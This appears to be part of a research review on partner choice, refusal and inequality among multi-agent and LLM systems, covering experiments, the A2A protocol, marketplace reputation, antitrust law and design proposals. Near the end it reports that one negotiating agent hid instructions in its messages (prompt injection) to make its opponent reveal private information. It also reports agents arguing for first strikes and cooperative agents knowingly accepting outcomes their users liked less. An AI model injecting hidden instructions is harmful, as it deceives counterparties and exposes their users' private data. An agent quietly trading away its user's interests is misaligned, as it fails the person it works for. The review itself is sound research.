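Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested partner avoidance among agents that learn by trial and error. In each round, every agent saw what each of the others had done in its last game, then picked one to play with. The chosen agent couldn't refuse. All agents learned in the same way and had the same payoffs: 3 each if both cooperated, 1 each if both defected, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defected.

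Agents paired at random learned to defect and never stopped. Agents that could choose their partners eventually cooperated, but after about 2,500 training episodes they had become good at finding cooperators and were exploiting them. Exploitation began to fall after about 5,000 episodes, as more agents learned to play tit for tat. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at about 10,000 episodes and stabilised after 15,000.

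So free choice at first made it easier for exploiters to find victims, and retaliation then stopped them. Retaliation works well in this game because defecting against an exploiter raises the victim's payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts the exploiter's from 4 to 1. It works much less well against a bully. With the hawk-dove payoffs used earlier and *f* = 0.6, a victim that fights back loses its 0.4 and cuts the bully's payoff only from 1 to 0.6. The experiment therefore doesn't show that learning agents could restrain a stronger partner by retaliating.

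Agents that punished a defector also attracted fewer partners, because others could see only an agent's last move and couldn't tell punishment from defection. A follow-up, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), suggests that agents can learn to make this distinction. Its agents came to prefer partners that cooperated or punished justly, and they cooperated more than agents that could punish but not choose partners.

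Other successors studied leaving. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed a rule called "out for tat", under which two agents stay together only if both cooperate. Otherwise, the agent draws a new partner at random. Suppose a partner's cooperation is worth *b* to an agent, and the agent gives up *c* whenever it cooperates itself. If agents play two rounds before updating their behaviour, cooperation grows when

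*b* × *V* > 2*c*

where *V* is the variance in how often the members of the population cooperate. If everybody cooperates equally often, *V* is zero and leaving achieves nothing, because the next partner will be just like the last one. The variance can't be greater than 1/4, so *b* has to be more than eight times *c*. Longer episodes relax this condition. When agents always stayed or always switched, the population ended up defecting.

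The condition may be harder to meet in a population of LLM agents that all run on one model. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used copies of Llama 4 to repeat a large experiment originally done with people. They fixed each agent's partners or reshuffled them at random. On a fixed grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.069 among LLM agents and 0.170 among people. The variance among LLM agents was therefore about a sixth as large, so by the formula, *b* would have to be about six times as large relative to *c*. The difference was much smaller on an irregular network (0.148 against 0.158). A market with many different models would presumably be more varied.

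### Contests that agents can't refuse

Learning agents that start out equal can also develop lasting advantages over one another. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents on a hawk-dove game. They paired agents at random, and each agent saw only its opponent's identity. A hawk got 5 against a dove, which lost 2. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks lost 10 each.

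Each pair settled into a relationship in which one agent usually played hawk and the other dove. In most populations, these relationships formed a strict ranking. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, roughly as many as random rankings would produce. When Rachum and colleagues made it harder for agents to identify their opponents, the relationships became weaker.

The top agent in this game is no better at fighting than the bottom one, so rank depends entirely on what others have learned to expect. Ranks can even outlast the agents that first held them. When the researchers put two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers typically reproduced about 80% of the original relationships among themselves, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

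In a strict ranking, the average payoffs per encounter are:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

Rachum and colleagues' agents could not reject an encounter, but adding that option would be an easy way to test whether rejection can undo a hierarchy. If rejecting gave an agent 0, the lower-ranked agent in each pair should always reject, because it loses 2 by giving way. The higher-ranked agent would then have nobody to dominate. It could win its partner back by taking turns, which would earn each of them 1.5 on average.

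Later experiments produced similar roles in other settings. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two identical agents had to get past each other without colliding, and one learned to go straight ahead while the other learned to step aside. Rachum and colleagues proposed combining their approach with LLM agents, but the closest LLM experiments involve different contests.

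*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) used a repeated security dilemma, in which each side has reason to fear an attack and may strike first. Every observed game with a finite number of rounds ended in conflict. Having more than two powers raised the probability of war by 16 percentage points. Some agents openly argued for dominance or a first strike.

Inequality can also weaken restraint when agents compete without fighting. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. If two agents value the whole resource at 2, self-interested bidding leads each to bid 0.5 and gain 0.5. If both bid only 0.1, they get the same shares and gain 0.9 each. Agents learned to keep their bids low after a prompt explained this advantage. But when agents differed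 greatly in how much they stood to gain, they stopped matching each other's bids once that became too expensive. The agents could not choose a different competitor.

### LLM agents that can leave

An agent that can't leave has few defences against a partner that always defects. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), pairs played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Adding persistent defectors reduced GPT-5.5's cooperation rate from 95% to 83%, although the defectors' own moves accounted for part of that drop.

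In Tonini and Galke's (2025) *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, six copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which either player could end a match after any round and move on to its next opponent. Each player had too few rounds in total to play every match to its full length, so leaving a bad partner saved rounds for a better one.

The researchers compared three tournaments. In the first, everyone played everyone else for individual points. In the second, players faced only the rival team. The third combined team competition with matches between teammates, and two of the three models tested cooperated most in this version. Players could leave in all three tournaments, so the results don't show what difference leaving made. No player was stronger than another, and players couldn't choose whom they played next.

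Agents that are free to leave their partners may not use that freedom well. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) connected eight agents in a network. In each of 16 rounds, an agent could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents. Agents then had chances to drop a neighbour or add a new one. The researchers used four small models and, in the mixed groups, ran two agents on each.

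In the mixed groups, Mistral agents cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi3 agents at most 37%. If the other six agents had cut off both Phi3 agents, agents could have averaged at most four neighbours. They ended up averaging between 5 and 6.5, depending on the starting network. In the densest network, 26 of the 28 possible ties existed, so at least ten of the twelve possible ties between Phi3 agents and the rest remained. The other agents kept these neighbours at their own expense, though the Phi3 agents seldom gave anything back. Stronger models might do better. Agents also considered only one randomly selected tie at a time, and the study had no fixed network for comparison.

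In Ren, Fu and colleagues' (2025) *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, agents with more information about each other did isolate exploiters. After each encounter, agents updated their opinion of their partner, decided whether to gossip about it, and chose whether to keep the connection. In three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived with this system and collapsed without it. Removing any one component reduced cooperation, so the ability to cut ties seems to have worked together with gossip rather than alone.

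Ren and colleagues found that LLM agents preferred to pass on good news about others, whereas people tend to favour bad news. This preference could help a bully, because its victims' warnings would spread slowly. The agents in the experiment were equally powerful, so it doesn't show whether victims would leave a stronger partner.

LLM agents seem less willing to exclude a member by vote. The agents in Rehm's shared fishery rarely passed a law that named the member to be excluded. When Rehm turned on extended reasoning, 11 of 40 groups got through a severe shortage without starvation, and all 11 did so by reducing their membership.

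### Which partners LLM agents pick

Models of partner choice assume that agents prefer partners that treat them well. *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of choice. A host agent received a task and descriptions of six candidate partners. The instructions stated that all six had the same capability, speed and cost, and differed only in personality. The host and the candidates ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

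| Candidate's personality | Share of 150 choices |
|---|---|
| Conscientious | 68.7% |
| Open to new ideas | 22.0% |
| Neurotic | 9.3% |
| Extraverted, agreeable or balanced | 0% |

Hosts picked the open candidate for every creative task and the conscientious one for nearly all planning and problem-solving tasks. They sometimes chose the neurotic candidate for analytical work because they expected it to check for mistakes. In another 225 trials, the researchers gave the hosts personalities too, and hosts chose partners like themselves less often than they would have by chance. No host chose the agreeable candidate in any of the 375 trials.

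The results suggest that a few words in a profile can determine which candidate gets nearly all the work. If agents choose from profiles and not from experience, a bully could attract partners by describing itself as careful and reliable. The results don't show that LLM agents would ignore unfair treatment, though. The hosts had little reason to value agreeableness, because they had nothing to divide with their partners and never worked with them. Candidates also couldn't turn a host down.

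### Cooperation without partner choice

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared other ways of sustaining cooperation. Six models played four games in which each player does best by defecting, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. In one version, the same partners met repeatedly. In two others, agents met random partners and saw a record of those partners' past behaviour. Agents could also delegate their moves to a mediator, or sign contracts under which players paid each other for particular actions. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

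In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 if it exploits its partners or receives payments from them.

| Mechanism | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Reputation: partner's own record | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
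| Reputation: also the records of its past partners | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 |

Contracts produced the highest average payoff and the largest gap between models. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, did worst with both contracts and mediators. Repeated play produced a lower total payoff but divided it more evenly. A mechanism that makes agents cooperate can still leave the weaker ones with much lower payoffs.

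CoopEval's comparison does not include partner choice. An agent could turn down a contract or a mediator, but it had to play with whichever partner it got. This may help explain why reputation worked so poorly. Agents nearly always defected when they saw that their partner had just defected, and this then went on their own record. If they had been able to refuse to play, they could have protected themselves without looking like defectors. A good record would also have brought them more partners, as it did for Anastassacos and colleagues' agents. CoopEval did not test either possibility.

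### Populations that evolve

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned the most. Average scores rose to at least 0.99 under repeated play, mediation and contracts. Part of the improvement came because less successful models became rarer, rather than because they were treated better.

Other studies let the agents' instructions or strategies evolve. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised their successors. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o.

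Pilgrim and colleagues built a market of twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer to an arithmetic problem. New agents with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. One version of the market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other charged them 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote, but paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

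After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market and fallen from 37% to 10% in the second. In the second market, an agent that wrote 300 tokens per answer lost 200 units per round and went bankrupt in the sixth, while one that wrote 160 tokens lasted until the seventeenth. The agents didn't know the payment rules, so they weren't deliberately giving up accuracy to write shorter answers.

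These agents never dealt with each other, and no customer could refuse a bad answer. In the second market, customers who left after bad answers would have rewarded accuracy, but only if they could tell that the answers were wrong. The experiment is a reason to study which traits partner choice selects for over time, as well as how agents respond to it within a single run.

### The missing experiment

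None of these studies combines a lasting advantage, a resource that the stronger side can take by force, and the freedom to refuse a partner. A search of arXiv found no other study that does. The table shows how close the main studies come.

| Study | Lasting advantage | Prize can be taken | Refusal allowed | Tested with and without choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | No | No | Avoiding | Yes |
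| Rachum and colleagues | Ranks that agents learned | Yes | None | No |
| Tonini and Galke | No | No | Leaving | No |
| Ren and colleagues | No | No | Leaving | As part of a larger system |
| Borah | Set by the rules | Yes | None | No |
| Project Deal | Better model | No | Avoiding and rejecting | No |

An experiment to fill the gap could use twenty LLM agents, four strong and sixteen weak, that compete in pairs for slots on a machine. In each round, the experimenter pairs the agents at random and tells each pair which agent asked first, with either equally likely to be named. The agents then play hawk or dove for the payoffs used throughout, with *f* = 0.6 for a strong agent that fights a weak one. If two equally strong agents fight, neither gains anything.

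The experimenter would vary three things:

- **Pairing.** Agents either have to accept their partner or can reject it and pair up with another willing agent.
- **Visibility.** Agents either see who is strong or see only names that stay the same throughout.
- **Switching cost.** Rejecting a partner costs 0.05 or 0.5 each time.

The two costs lie on either side of 0.3, the most that a weak agent should give up to swap a bully for a partner that follows a convention. The cost makes no difference when agents can't refuse, so there are only six distinct conditions.

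Suppose agents of equal strength follow a convention based on who asked first, strong agents bully weak ones, and weak agents give way to any agent they know to be strong. The averages per round would be:

| Condition | Weak agents | Strong agents | Encounters that are fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing, strength hidden | 0.59 | 0.78 | 17% |
| Random pairing, strength visible | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0% |
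| Free choice, visible, cost 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Free choice, visible, cost 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0% |

The first row describes agents that haven't yet learned whom they are facing. Over 50 rounds, a weak agent would meet each strong one two or three times, so results with hidden strength should gradually approach those with visible strength. The two most unequal conditions are among the three without fights, so the experimenter should also report each side's share of the payoffs, after subtracting switching costs.

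The agents might not behave as predicted. If weak agents reject bullies even at a cost of 0.5, they are giving up some of their payoff to avoid unfair treatment, as some of Raihani and Barclay's participants did. If they accept bullies at a cost of 0.05, they are failing to use an option that would help them. Strong agents might also start taking turns to avoid rejection. This would earn them about as much as dealing only with each other, so to distinguish the two, the experimenter would have to record who dealt with whom and how they played, as well as their payoffs.

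The experiment needs a control group of twenty equally strong agents because ranks can emerge without any difference in strength, as they did among Rachum and colleagues' agents. Names should stay the same in every condition, because hiding identity along with strength would change two things at once. Another useful comparison would let agents choose whom to approach but not whom to turn away, to separate the effects of avoiding partners from those of rejecting them.

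The payoff for sitting out also needs a fixed value. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) presents a theoretical model in which a small payoff for opting out is enough to produce almost full cooperation. A generous payoff could make partner choice look more effective than it is, so the strictest test would set the payoff to zero.

The experiment is feasible. Ten runs of 50 rounds in each condition, plus ten control runs, would require about 70,000 hawk-or-dove moves, compared with more than 50,000 decisions in CoopEval. Agents in the same run influence each other, so the analysis should count each run as one observation, as Pilgrim and colleagues did.

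In this first version, the rules decide who wins a fight. A second version could give both agents the same short task whenever they fight, and award the slot to the one with the better answer. Strong agents would run on a more capable model, which might also help them foresee that bullying would drive partners away. Comparing the two versions would show whether greater capability makes agents bully more or bully more carefully.

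## Refusal in deployed agent protocols and marketplaces

Agent2Agent (A2A) gives AI agents a standard way to turn each other down. It is an open protocol that lets one agent hand work to another, even if different companies built them. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Version 1.0 became final on March 12, 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August.

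### One request, step by step

Suppose an agent needs an hour on a machine by this evening and wants to buy it from another agent. Under version 1.0, the exchange goes like this:

1. The buyer's agent downloads the seller's "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's name, skills, connection methods and login requirements. It can also get cards from a directory or from a list its developer supplied.
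2. It looks for a connection method that both sides support. If it finds none, it can't deal with this seller.
3. It sends its request. The seller's agent either answers with a single message or opens a task, which has its own identifier and status.
4. The seller's agent starts work, asks for more information or a login, or sets the status to "rejected". It can attach a text that explains why.
5. If the seller's agent rejects the task, the buyer's agent can open a new task with the same seller or try another one.

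Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a rejected task accepts no further messages. Rejection is also final in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a deployed version of the protocol. But none of the protocol's core operations blocks a sender, so a bully can immediately open a new task. The seller has to use its own access controls to keep the bully out.

Sellers' agents can therefore reject a visitor, which hosts in Foley and colleagues' simulations could not do. Buyers' agents can avoid a seller by not writing to it. Leaving is less certain. A client can ask to cancel a task, but the specification doesn't guarantee the cancellation will succeed.

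A seller can also use up a buyer's time by delaying its answer. Ghumare notes that in version 1.0, the sender of a request waits by default until the task ends or needs input. If the buyer's agent has two hours left and the seller's agent rejects the request after 90 minutes, a rival that needs an hour can no longer finish in time. A careful developer can avoid this by telling the agent not to wait and having it ask several sellers at once.

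The protocol standardises cards, tasks, messages and finished work, but not bargaining. An agent that wants a better price has to say so in an ordinary message. The status for requesting more input keeps a task open, so agents could use it to make counteroffers if both sides understood it that way.

### Who decides

A2A lets whoever builds and runs an agent decide what it rejects. The developer writes the code that accepts or rejects tasks, the user may set limits such as a lowest price, and the operator of the server controls who can send requests. On Google Cloud's service, for example, a client needs the platform's authorisation to send a message. These parties' interests can differ. A marketplace that earns a commission on completed deals misses out on that commission whenever an agent refuses a deal, even if the refusal is good for the user.

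An agent also needs accurate information about what its user wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about their taste. Agents then traded the books on their behalf. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An agent with this error rate will sometimes refuse a book its user would have preferred. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their users, and less because of how they traded.

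Users can fix some decisions in advance. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a buyer and a seller who each give their agent a binding mandate before it sees any private information about a deal. The seller's agent must leave the buyer a share η of what the product is worth, and the buyer's agent must demand at least a share σ. Each agent relies on its own estimate of that worth, *m*ₛ for the seller's agent and *m*ʙ for the buyer's. They can trade only if

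(1 − η)*m*ₛ ≤ (1 − σ)*m*ʙ

Suppose both mandates give the buyer 20% of the product's value. If the seller's agent values the product at 120 and the buyer's agent values it at 100, the seller asks 96 and the buyer can pay at most 80. The buyer's agent refuses, although both sides followed the same fairness rule. A record that counted refusals as evidence of bullying would wrongly count this one against the seller.

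### Identity and the price of a new name

Refusal protects an agent only if the agent knows whom it is refusing. An A2A card can carry a digital signature, which helps a client check that the card is unaltered and comes from a recognised signer. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* explains that signing is optional. A signature also doesn't prove that the card's agent deals fairly, or by itself stop the same owner from registering again under another name.

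Xie's model gives a rough idea of what a new name is worth to a bully. Each relationship has a distance *r*, which starts at 1, and the seller's profit from the relationship is divided by *r*. If the seller asks a price *p* above the buyer's limit *c*, the distance in the next period is

*r*′ = 1 + ρ(*r* − 1) + γ(*p* − *c*)

up to some maximum. The last term applies only if the buyer can attribute the offer to the seller. Otherwise, asking too much has no lasting effect. An attributable offer does damage even if the buyer rejects it, because it reveals what the seller was willing to try.

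In one of Xie's numerical examples, ρ is 0.78 and γ is 1.5. A seller that asks 0.4 too much raises the distance from 1 to 1.6 and loses 37.5% of its profit in the next period. The damage then fades by 22% per period, and the total loss is about two periods' normal profit. If a new name costs less than that and strangers treat the seller like any other newcomer, the seller does better by abandoning its old name.

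Making new names expensive, for instance by requiring a deposit, would deter this but also keep out honest newcomers. Marketplaces could instead give strangers less trust until they have a record. Foley and colleagues' agents happen to do something similar. A visitor that earns 1 in every round builds up a total weight of about 100 across familiar hosts, while a new host would start with a weight of 1. A bully that returned under one new name would get about 1% of that visitor's trips, but if it registered a hundred names at once, it would at first get about half of the trips.

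An owner can also make a market look more competitive than it is by selling under several names. An agent that receives poor offers from five sellers may conclude that it can't do better, even if all five belong to the same owner. Sellers with different owners could also share a pricing system without the buyer noticing, because A2A agents don't have to disclose what model they run on or how they reach decisions.

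### Records and alternatives

A card describes what an agent can do, but it doesn't normally include a record of how the agent has treated others, and the agent or its operator supplies the description. This is a weakness if agents choose partners by a few words in a profile, as the hosts running on Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the personality experiment.

Pooled records could help agents notice losses too small for any one of them to detect, but the records would have to measure the right thing. In the CoopEval experiments, agents that defected in response to a defection damaged their own reputations. Similarly, a marketplace that published only completion rates could make agents that turned down bullies look unreliable. Owners can also manipulate records by trading with themselves or filing false complaints about a rival.

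If a bully's record stays on one marketplace, the bully can start afresh on the next. An honest seller whose record can't move loses its reputation by leaving, so the marketplace can charge it more before leaving becomes worthwhile. A record that moves with the agent would help with both problems, but it would also carry any false complaints, so agents would need a way to appeal.

A2A doesn't yet provide a common place for such records. A2A Project's *agent discovery*, an older page, described a standard directory interface as something to explore in future. A later version, Agentic Portal's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, still reports no standard. Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* lists many schemes for identifying and finding agents, several of them still drafts. A good record under one scheme may therefore be useless to an agent that uses another.

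How agents find each other also affects how many alternatives they have. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft internet standard from July, distinguishes searching before a task starts from searching when a need arises. An agent with a fixed list of three sellers has no other seller to try if all three make bad offers. An agent that can search during the task may find others, but cards don't have to state prices, so it will often have to open a task with each seller to get an offer.

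### When the strong refuse

Strong parties can also use refusal to keep out agents that help others compare offers. A current example is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose AI shopping tool buys things on Amazon for users. The public dispute began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the tool from Amazon's platform, according to *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (PYMNTS, 2026).

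The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that ban on August 4. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the tool broke computer hacking laws by accessing its servers. They reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

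Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. That doesn't end the dispute, since the underlying lawsuit was continuing as of August, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

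The ruling seems narrower than Rijo's conclusion that retailers now face agents that no statute lets them bar. It concerned a temporary ban and a claim under hacking laws. The court found that those laws probably don't prohibit the agent's visits, but that doesn't mean a shop must serve it.

Shoppers can still buy elsewhere when a marketplace bans outside agents, but comparing shops takes them longer. Suppose a shopper could save $8 by buying elsewhere. If an agent can check every shop in seconds, the shopper will probably switch. If the shopper has to search by hand for half an hour, many will stay and pay the extra $8. The ban therefore makes switching harder, and as in the bargaining models, a weaker side with no practical alternative can't expect a good share.

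Shoppers don't always gain from open access. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform that lists only some products and an AI assistant that can search all of them. With one selection of listed products, the assistant always made consumers as a group better off at the platform's expense. With another, it sometimes benefited the platform and hurt consumers as a group, and in a few cases it benefited both. Even in those few cases, some consumers lost, partly because the prices of the platform's listed products rose.

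A general duty to admit every agent would also take away small sellers' power to refuse bullies. A shop with one server may have good reason to turn away an agent that sends thousands of requests. A duty that applied only to dominant platforms, with exceptions for security and excessive traffic, would leave small sellers free to refuse. Regulators would then have to decide which platforms are dominant and whether a claimed security risk is real.

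### When a joint refusal becomes a boycott

The four agents that shared a machine with a faster one could restrain it only if all of them refused to help. Their owners might break the law by agreeing that their agents would refuse. In the United States, a business may generally choose whom it deals with, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. European Union law also prohibits anticompetitive agreements between businesses.

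A boycott can be illegal even when the boycotters are the weaker side. In 1983, lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants for low government fees agreed to take no new cases until the fees rose, and the city raised them. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, without requiring proof that the lawyers had market power. US law gives striking employees some protection that independent businesses generally don't have.

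Courts don't treat every joint exclusion this severely. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled one of its members. The Supreme Court declined to condemn this automatically, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. US courts would probably draw similar distinctions among agents' owners:

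| What happens | Likely treatment under US law |
|---|---|
| Each owner's agent refuses the bully after its own bad experience | Generally lawful |
| Each agent consults a shared record and decides for itself | Generally lawful if the owners have no understanding to refuse |
| Competing owners agree to refuse the bully until it offers better terms | High risk of an illegal boycott |
| Competing owners use one vendor's blocklist, each knowing that the others will follow it | Possibly an agreement |
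| A marketplace expels the bully for breaking published rules | Depends on the marketplace's power and the effect on competition |
| One company tells all its own agents to refuse the bully | Generally lawful, since a company can't conspire with itself |

Software agents make it harder to say what counts as an agreement. If competing agents message each other and settle on a refusal that no owner ordered, a court would have to decide whether the owners are responsible. The messages would at least leave better evidence than a conversation between people usually does.

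The safest form of refusal is therefore the individual avoidance that Foley and colleagues modelled, but it can't protect agents that share a pool.

### Designs for unequal agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect more capable assistants to negotiate better deals. They think this advantage could exceed the one some people have in existing markets, because agents can negotiate so often. An edge of $2.45 per deal, as in Project Deal, would add up to $2,450 over a thousand deals.

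Their proposals include auctions to allocate resources fairly and payments between agents that want the same thing. In one example, two assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other pays it in a special currency, which the assistant that gave way can spend later on something its user cares about more. With the hawk-dove payoffs used earlier, a payment of 0.3 from the hawk to the dove would give each of them 0.7 in a single encounter, so they wouldn't need to take turns.

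Such payments restrain a strong agent only if it can't take the prize without paying and can run out of money. Suppose two agents each start with 3 units of the currency. The strong one can buy priority ten times in a row at 0.3 units each, but then it has to give way and earn some back. If its owner can top up the account with ordinary money, it never has to give way. Tomašev and colleagues use "permeability" for how much an agent economy and the outside economy affect each other, and they name growing inequality as one of the main risks of high permeability. Closing off the agent economy has drawbacks too, because a currency with no outside value gives owners little reason to take part.

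Xie proposes verification instead. An owner might prove what it authorised its agent to do, which data the agent used, and that the agreed pricing code produced the offer. When a claim depends on all three proofs, their coverage rates multiply, so 90% coverage of each gives only 73% overall. None of these proofs shows what a product is worth.

Even so, verification can make both sides less defensive. In one of Xie's examples, a seller that can't prove restraint sometimes charges a price that only the keenest buyers will pay, and the buyer responds by demanding at least 25% of the estimated value. When the seller can prove its restraint, it sets a price that every buyer accepts, and the buyer lowers its demand to 5%. Xie's figures imply these results per period:

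| | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted | 76% | 100% |
| Seller's profit | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Buyer's gain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Buyer's share of the total | 35% | 35% |

The buyer also avoids the cost of running the stricter mandate, which Xie sets at 0.22. Both sides are better off because they complete more deals, but the buyer's share of the value they create stays about the same. The buyer in this model gets nothing if it refuses, so verification reduces mistrust without giving the buyer an alternative seller. Xie also finds that sellers may provide too little verification when they don't benefit from the checking costs it saves buyers, or too much when it helps them extract more from buyers.

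In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers serve their clients while keeping outcomes fair. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, Anthropic is working on norms for how its models should behave once they are in a negotiation, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. It has also reportedly explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without overriding the other side's interests.

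Some suspicion is justified. 凤凰网 also describes more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School. In one, an agent hid instructions in its messages (prompt injection) to try to make its opponent reveal private information.

Anthropic's published evidence comes from Project Swap, released in September, before the report. When its researchers reran the book market with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This suggests that instructing models to follow negotiating norms may do little to close the gap between strong and weak models. Training models to follow those norms might do more, but Project Swap didn't compare the two approaches.

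Restraint can also work against the user. 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough did slightly better in the book market, while some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users liked less so that everyone would get one. Most colleagues swapping books would probably accept that, but a user negotiating a salary or rent may not, and could switch to a company whose agents concede less. A company that adopts a norm of restraint alone could therefore lose customers unless its rivals follow or the other side rewards restraint with better deals.
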